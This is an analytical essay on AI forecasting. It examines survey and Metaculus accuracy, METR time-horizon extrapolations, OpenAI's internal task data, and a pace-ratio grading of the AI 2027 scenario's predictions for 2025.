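Accuracy on benchmarks can support an HLMI date only if people who gave other dates forecast the benchmarks less accurately, and here they did not. The AI Futures Project noted that the crowd had a median HLMI date of 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, so "naively" the world was roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. It was right to add "naively", because people with later dates were at least as accurate, and the same reasoning applied to them would put the world on track for a later date.

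A clear win for one group would not have settled much either, since all the respondents were scored on the same five benchmarks in one year. Those results can hardly show which group is right when their main disagreement may be about what benchmarks mean.

The leaderboard has a similar problem, because it ranks people who had seen o3's scores together with people who answered before o3. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 overall, but eighth in the earlier group. Two of his colleagues, who answered later, came 10th and 16th. Eli Lifland, who resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, kept his own entry anonymous because of that role.

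### Ajeya Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra came third on the leaderboard. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and reviewed them a year later on Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue. Critics usually say that AI forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use, but her errors ran the opposite way. She evidently ranked high despite these biases because her errors were smaller than most other participants'.

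In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks (those estimated to take people over eight hours) at least once. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR may not be able to measure horizons that long, so it may not be possible to test either number properly.

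Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has been more accurate so far. She expected 169 by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the best score would pass 169 in under two months.

She also listed five matched pairs of tasks. For each pair, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one.

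| Field | Probably possible by the end of 2026 | Probably not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match top players at a complex new game |
| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 guests | A wedding for 100 guests |
| Film | A somewhat coherent four-minute video | A ten-minute film of festival standard |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | An excellent ten-hour text adventure |
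| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | A paper fit for a top journal |

The pairs are a good design because they show whether she expected too much or too little progress. If AI progresses much faster than she expected, she will be right about the first column and wrong about the second. If it stalls, the opposite will happen. In the summer she decided that AI had already disproved her forecast about the mathematics paper, but when she looked closer, she found the case more ambiguous.

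Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test was whether dismissing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but in March she still thought it was about right.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon at the end of the year. Traders forecast the same number in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, and put the middle of their distribution between three and a half and four months. The result will come from METR's updated tasks if they are a clear successor of comparable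 difficulty, so somebody will have to judge whether the tasks that METR added in November 2026 meet that condition.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus has asked about AGI continuously since 2020, so its questions show how one crowd's opinion has moved. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest distribution and averages them, giving more weight to recent ones. If n is a forecast's place in order of age, with 1 for the oldest, then

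weight ∝ e^√n

The community median is the date by which the averaged distribution reaches 50%. Metaculus usually prints it with the dates for 25% and 75%.

When a question has 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts carry about half the total weight in the median. This keeps old forecasts from holding the median in place, but it also means that a few dozen people can move a forecast that newspapers attribute to nearly two thousand.

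### What counts as general AI

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, posted the question that Metaculus now labels "weakly general AI". The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
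- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to work out what "it" refers to.
- Beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams.
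- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified, so that it could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game. A chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program would not qualify. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases.

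"First general AI" is a separate and harder question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records most of its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows images and audio. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Steinhardt also used. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a large model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. The fourth criterion, the only one that has much to do with coding agents, is a score of 90% on a set of interview-style programming problems. It also appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

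### The medians since 2023

In July 2023 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was January 2026, according to The Decoder. A year earlier it had been October 2042. January 2026 passed without a resolution, and so did October 2025, an earlier median recorded in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* A well-calibrated forecaster's median passes without the event half the time, so neither miss is a serious failure by itself.

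| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | Time left | First general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

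In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the weak question was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, even though AI benchmark scores were exceeding most forecasts during that period. By 26 October 2026, the median forecasts for both questions were much earlier again.

On that date, the 25% point for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. A past date can be a valid forecast because the question resolves to the day when a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judges decide later that it qualified. A forecaster can therefore reasonably think that such a system already exists but nobody has tested it yet. Some of the probability probably also comes from old forecasts that forecasters never updated.

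### Whether the criteria explain the delay

The weak question depends on a few old tests that AI companies have little reason to run, so the later dates in early 2026 do not necessarily conflict with fast progress. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, or three of the four. He credited the three successes to GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, although the question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. On Manifold, a trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 gave the Atari game and the single-system rule as his reasons.

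The Turing test may not have been passed either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute tests. An expert judge with more time could still ask a commercial chatbot for something its maker forbids and recognise it by the refusal. A developer could train a model to avoid this, but would gain little commercially.

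From October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for the weak question moved ten months later, while the date for the general question moved about eight months earlier. Growing pessimism about AI as a whole would have pushed both dates later. A difference like this is what we would expect if the criteria caused the delay, because the two questions have different obstacles.

The passage of time also explains part of the shift. If a forecaster thinks somebody has the same chance of running the missing Atari test each month, every month without news moves her median a month later, even though she has learned nothing about AI. Almost 11 months passed between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, so this could account for about two-thirds of the 16-month shift.

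Neither explanation accounts for the autumn changes. Between July and October 2026, the forecast date for the weak question moved almost a year earlier and the date for the general question moved two years earlier, under the same criteria. Forecasters may have responded to the release of GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem, which both came in those months. But the general question also requires assembling a model car, and progress in mathematics doesn't directly help with that. Either forecasters treat the criteria loosely, as a stand-in for general progress, or they expect advances in mathematics and coding to speed up robotics.

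Answers to a third Metaculus question suggest that many forecasters do not apply the criteria strictly. The question is how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding this to the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* AI. A year earlier, the same sum gave July 2030, almost three years before general AI. Adding medians is only approximate, and just 357 people answered the third question. Still, it would be odd for superintelligence to come first unless the model car requirement delays only "general AI".

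### Bias in the questions that have resolved

The AGI questions cannot yet show whether the Metaculus crowd tends to predict faster or slower progress than actually occurs. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for such a bias in shorter-run questions. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had commissioned 111 of these questions with prize money in 2019, and 69 had clear results by June 2023.

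For each question, Prieto found where the result fell in the crowd's distribution. Across all 69 questions, the positions were spread evenly enough to be consistent with an unbiased crowd, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers grew more slowly. Economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but the difference could be due to chance.

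Prieto was cautious about interpreting the results, which seem to suggest that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests and has surprisingly little effect elsewhere. Some questions about computing power concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations and not for AI. The number of new papers over six months depends a good deal on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

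The crowd was not very accurate. On the Metaculus scale, a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the range scores zero, and higher is better. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions about quantities or dates. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Having more forecasters did not help, and forecasts made further ahead were no worse.

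When the crowd's forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, results would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

The biases that Prieto found did not carry over to 2025. AI Digest's respondents were close on benchmarks overall but far too low on revenue, the only economic measure in their survey. Raising their benchmark forecasts and lowering their revenue forecasts to correct for the earlier biases would have made the SWE-bench Verified and revenue forecasts worse.

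## Extrapolating the length of tasks

Surveys, tournaments and Metaculus collect people's judgements about AI. Another way to forecast is to extend a line drawn through past measurements, which relies less on opinion, although someone still has to choose the measurements. METR published the best-known forecast of this kind in March 2025 and later revised it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

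### METR's projection

Kwa and colleagues took the 50% time horizon, H, of 12 leading models and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

ln H = a + b × release date

A straight line on this scale means that H doubles in a fixed time, T = ln 2 / b. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, T was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To find when the horizon will reach some target, a forecaster counts the doublings needed:

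Date reached = starting date + T × log₂(target / starting horizon)

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. A 40-hour working week is 4.4 doublings longer, and a working month of 167 hours is 6.5 doublings longer. If each doubling takes 207 days, the horizon would reach a week in autumn 2027 and a month around the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central date for a month was slightly later, mid-2029, because they extrapolated from the fitted trend line, and o3 was above it.

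The paper gives an 80% range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in one place and mid-2028 to mid-2031 in another. These ranges cover only random error and choices of method. The paper attributes most of its uncertainty to whether the trend would change and whether its tasks resembled real work, so a forecast that included these would have had a much wider range.

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date far more than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, a month-long horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

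### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. The predictions in this table are calculated from the 60-minute horizon by simple arithmetic.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Horizon on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
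| 207 days | METR's fit to models since 2019 | 3.2 hours |
| Four months | More recent estimates | About 7 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024 | About 15 hours |
| – | METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

Only the 12-hour figure includes METR's March 2026 correction, so the starting figure and all three predictions may be up to a fifth too high.

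The measurement is closest to the 89-day prediction, but the interval around it also includes the four-month one. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the long-run trend implied about 4 hours, the four-month rate about 10 and the 89-day rate about 22. METR's interval for the model was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes both of the faster predictions. The long-run trend was too slow, but these measurements are too imprecise to determine which of the faster rates was right.

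METR calculated the 89-day doubling time almost a year after February 2025, but Kwa and colleagues had already seen a similar rate. In an early analysis fitted only to models from 2024, they found that the horizon doubled about every three months. They considered this too fragile to extrapolate, so they built a set of very short tasks to measure models back to 2019.

Kwa and colleagues had good reason to want more data. Even after they added models from early 2025, they had only seven leading models from the period since 2024. If models are evenly spaced and equally scattered around the line, a slope from seven models over 16 months is about six times as uncertain as one from 12 models over six years. But a longer series only helps if the same process produced all of it, and companies had recently begun training models to act as agents using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries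 a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kwa and colleagues also found that o3 was too far above the long-run line for chance to be a likely explanation (p = 0.006). By spring 2025, forecasters should therefore have given the faster trend a substantial probability.

Todd did so, but often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends because he could not tell whether progress would return to the slower one. In the example above, halfway between 3.2 and 15 hours on a logarithmic scale is about seven hours. That is a sensible median for an undecided forecaster, but a narrow interval around it would be a mistake because the forecaster believes the result will probably be near 3 or near 15 hours.

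Todd writes that he had corrected this by the end of 2025. He forecast that METR's 80% horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours, while most panellists expected three. To reach six hours from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months.

Growth may have sped up again in early 2026, but this is harder to establish. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the measurements are so noisy that the jump could be a statistical artefact.

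### Extrapolating benchmark scores

A benchmark score cannot double forever, because it stops at 100%. But under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd's second mistake was to treat the first rise as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%.

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises at a constant rate. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in six months, extending the trend in percentage points soon gives a very different forecast from extending the trend in log-odds.

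| Months from start | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 30% | 36% |
| 18 | 40% | 56% |
| 24 | 50% | 74% |

The choice of curve can make a large difference to a forecast. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% in the 13 months to the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 67% in September 2026, while an S-shaped curve reaches nearly 90%. The actual score was 94%.

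The S-shaped curve levels off at a score of 100%, so it would have predicted scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified, where about 16% of the problems have serious faults.

### The case for faster growth

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI could exist.

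This argument is sound, but it gives no date. Suppose that the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T / (1 − r)

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less time, it becomes infinite after 80 months. The first three doublings would take 10.8 months in the first case and 11.4 in the second, compared with 12 if the doubling time stayed constant. METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect such differences.

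In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the data well (R² of at least 0.96), while a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted poorly. They rejected more flexible curves because 12 AI models were too few to fit such curves reliably.

Readers of the forecasts sometimes drew stronger conclusions from a single model's result than it supported. One result can show that progress is behind a forecast curve without showing that the curve's shape is wrong. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve published with *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter was right that no model would come close that year, but the best 80% horizon reached about three hours in April 2026.

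The more practical reason to expect faster growth is that AI systems may speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected this speedup to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours. The main evidence that it has begun is METR's November 2026 estimate that AI development at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At the upper end, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about 40 days if horizon growth sped up in proportion.

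OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to five points, the faster rate would shorten the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7. Differences between the two versions could explain much of this gap.

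Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a steep acceleration in 2026 on another measure, how well the company's models predict text. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Growth driven by spending can stop when the spending stops, while automation could keep reinforcing itself.

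Whether AI progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI's index has been rising in a nearly straight line while METR's time horizon has been doubling, although both describe much the same models. This is a good reason to ignore claims that AI itself is improving exponentially. Forecasts of when agents will complete month-long tasks don't need such units, because they predict a date.

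### What could slow the trend

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost like an exponential, so a good fit to past data can't show whether a slowdown is coming. Forecasters have to look at what drives the growth. The computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that companies could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years. They expected more efficient methods to make up for part of the shortfall.

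Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up the growth in horizons. At first companies used far less computing power for it than for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they could increase that amount very quickly. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that once the two use about the same amount, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. The whole acceleration would then have put horizons less than a year ahead of the old trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

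Claude Opus 4.6 is some evidence against the smaller estimate. METR's original trend line, which reaches a one-month horizon in mid-2029, reaches 12 hours in about May 2027, so the model was about 15 months early. It was only about seven months early if its horizon was 5.3 hours, the lower end of its interval, and METR's change of tasks also raised some horizons. The slowdown may still be coming, but the boost has probably been larger than a one-time gain of less than a year.

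A forecaster who knows nothing about these mechanisms could use the trend's age instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years, but concedes that the assumption behind this figure may mean little for AI. In a simple version of this method, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a* / (*a* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years, and a 22% chance of ending sooner. But the faster trend began only in 2024, and the same formula gives it about a 45% chance of ending within two years. The choice of starting year therefore matters as much for this estimate as it does for the doubling time.

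### Task lengths inside AI companies

Ramez Naam has questioned what the measured lengths mean. In September 2026, he used figures that OpenAI had just published to argue that agents' progress on real research was much slower than the charts implied. In November, he added newer data from OpenAI and some from Google. He wrote in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents inside these companies succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

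He compared these lengths with the 80% horizons predicted from Epoch AI's index on METR's scale. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

The 33-fold gap is between OpenAI's data and an estimate for models that METR had not measured. On Naam's chart, the longest 80% horizon that METR has measured is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The agents that OpenAI used in October were newer and probably better, so the gap may be larger than 15-fold, but any estimate above that depends on converting one index to another.

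Much of the gap could also come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Adding comments to ten files took staff about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. AI agents failed at this task in all 30 attempts, which is unsurprising if its length is measured by the contractor's time rather than the staff's.

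On the repairs, agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would. If OpenAI's figures refer to researchers who know their own code, this effect alone could explain a 15-fold gap, but would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 7 unexplained in a 33-fold gap. Naam acknowledges the effect but puts it at no more than tenfold. He is still right that METR's number of hours greatly overstates how much of its own employees' time a company can save by using an agent.

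OpenAI's figures are also rougher than METR's in some respects, partly because nobody timed people on the tasks. In its September report, OpenAI estimated how long a person would have taken, used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. The success rate will rise if researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, and fall if they try more ambitious ones.

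### Clean and messy tasks

METR had warned from the start that its tests differed from real work. It wrote in its March 2025 announcement that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length.

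Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on METR's tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is METR's best evidence that the trend extends beyond clean tasks, but it is weak evidence about work as messy as a research paper, because METR had no such tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from such differences that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That goes too far, since agents' results on METR's own software repairs matched the contractors' times reasonably well. But METR tested only a few repairs, and replacing an employee also requires work that its tasks exclude, such as dealing with other people.

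Horizons can also be longer on some kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be four times as long. The difference may arise because an agent can keep working on such a task until the checks pass. The same model's horizon can therefore range from minutes to weeks, depending on the kind of work.

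### Growth at 50% and at 80%

If AI time horizons were shorter on real work than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, forecasts would only need to be pushed back by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take about 20 months at four months each. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did.

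OpenAI's published success rates for two ranges of task length allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's formula to those rates, treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
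| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so both sides can cite the same data. Kwa and colleagues had found nearly identical doubling times at the two levels (207 and 204 days), with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. By the end of 2025 it was almost 11 times shorter for Claude Opus 4.5, so the gap had begun to widen on METR's tasks too.

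The estimates in the 80% row are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those measured. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. Naam had more detailed monthly figures, which should give a more reliable estimate, but his comparison covers only four months at one company. Google published figures for only one period, which is not enough to measure growth.

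The success rate that matters depends on how people use the agent. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar, and it is too low for an agent that works without supervision. It may be enough for a programmer who can check the result in a few minutes. At OpenAI, an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour task is about seven doublings away, which would take about three years at one doubling every five months, or 11 years at one every 18 months.

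## Scoring the AI 2027 scenario

A trend in time horizons forecasts one quantity. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines dozens of forecasts in a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company. A panel beside the text adds numerical forecasts that change as the reader scrolls.

| Period | Events in the story |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI personal assistants are unreliable and few people use them, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work |
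| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres ever and trains Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, China steals it, and superhuman coders arrive in March |
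| Rest of 2027 | AI overtakes all humans at all tasks |

The 50% speedup means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so AI progress as a whole would be about 25% faster.

AI 2027 forecasts 2025 and 2026 largely by extending past trends. Its forecast for 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and it says the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

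Lifland, one of the main authors of *AI 2027*, explained in a comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) that the story's dates were close to most of the authors' modes but earlier than their medians. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Reaching that milestone in 2030 would mean events had moved at a constant 33 to 40% of the story's pace. Progress can therefore be well behind *AI 2027* and still be faster than Lifland expected.

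Another commenter argued that a story built from the most likely date for each step will tend to be too fast, because a step can arrive years late but only a little early. Choosing the most likely event each month can also make a story too uneventful. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. It is never the most likely outcome, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. AI 2027 therefore includes some surprises, and Lifland thinks it probably should have included more.

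### The pace ratio

The authors' method for learning from the story has four steps. They write a detailed account of how they think the future will go, wait, and then check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and make their forecast of the rest correspondingly faster or slower. For a single prediction, the comparison is

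Pace ratio = time the change takes in the story / time it actually took

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI's actual valuation reached that level in October. The rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, so the pace ratio is 2/6, or about a third.

Lifland mentioned in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the authors' own figure was 44%. Counting to the end of each month instead gives 3/7, or 43%. This small change in dates matters because the whole prediction covered only two or three months. Private companies' valuations also tend to jump when they sell shares, so one delayed sale can make growth look slow. By spring 2026 Lifland considered valuations about on schedule, close to the $1 trillion in the scenario for April.

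If a real value has not reached its target, the authors can estimate the pace of progress by finding when the scenario reached the actual value. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. Assuming a straight line between the two predicted scores, that is 2.5 of 13 points, or a pace of 19%. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that the best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was only 65.4% when the scenario came out. Starting there would give a pace of 46% for the same result.

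### The grading of 2025

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the story's pace.

| Measure | In the story | What happened | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Above 1 |
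| 80% time horizon | A rising curve | Close to the intended curve | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| AI software research uplift | Steady growth | Similar growth from a lower start | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted | Mostly near 1 |

The SWE-bench forecast of 85% was too high even for the end of the year, when the best score was 80.9%. Reaching 85% would have required models to pass some of the benchmark's faulty tests.

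The two ratios for the time horizon, 0.66 and 1.04, come from different curves. AI 2027's model produced many possible curves, and the published graph was meant to show a central one among those that lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Because of an error, it showed a curve that rose faster in 2025. Over the nine months from April to December, a ratio of 0.66 means that the published curve reached METR's latest measurement about three months before the end of the year. The intended curve reached it shortly after the year ended, which gives 1.04.

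The lower figure is the right one for scoring AI 2027 as published, because readers saw the wrong curve. The intended curve is more useful for judging whether AI was on course for superhuman coders in March 2027, though it is only one route to that date. The authors estimate that their newer model would have given a ratio between these two figures.

The intended curve also becomes very steep, reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. From Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, that requires eight doublings in 13 months, or about one every seven weeks. The best 80% horizon in April 2026, three to four hours, was roughly consistent with that pace. On a comparable path in the newer model, however, the horizon reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026. A result on schedule for one model could therefore be far behind schedule for the other.

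Uplift scored worst largely because AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The forecasters' estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the start. Readers could take the 17% to mean that AI's usefulness had grown about one-sixth as fast as predicted. Kokotajlo replied on Second Thoughts that the growth had been similar to what they expected, but from a lower level.

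Nobody can observe uplift directly, so this score depends on the authors' earlier and later guesses. The size of the largest training run is also uncertain. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. The authors' best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, but companies reveal too little for the authors to rule one out.

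The overall score depends on how the results are combined. Averaging the scores within categories and then taking the mean or median of the categories gives between 58% and 66%. The mean of the individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged about 58% for the mean of all 15 to be 75%.

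Weighting by category is reasonable because we learn little about what AI can do by counting computing power seven times. It also made the authors' forecasts look less accurate, so they did not choose the most flattering average. But the categories are not independent, since more computing power should produce better models, which bring in revenue and raise valuations.

### Predictions without numbers

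AI 2027's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up expenses, but that few people would use them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation in which it books a trip, and few people adopted it. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic reported in September that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

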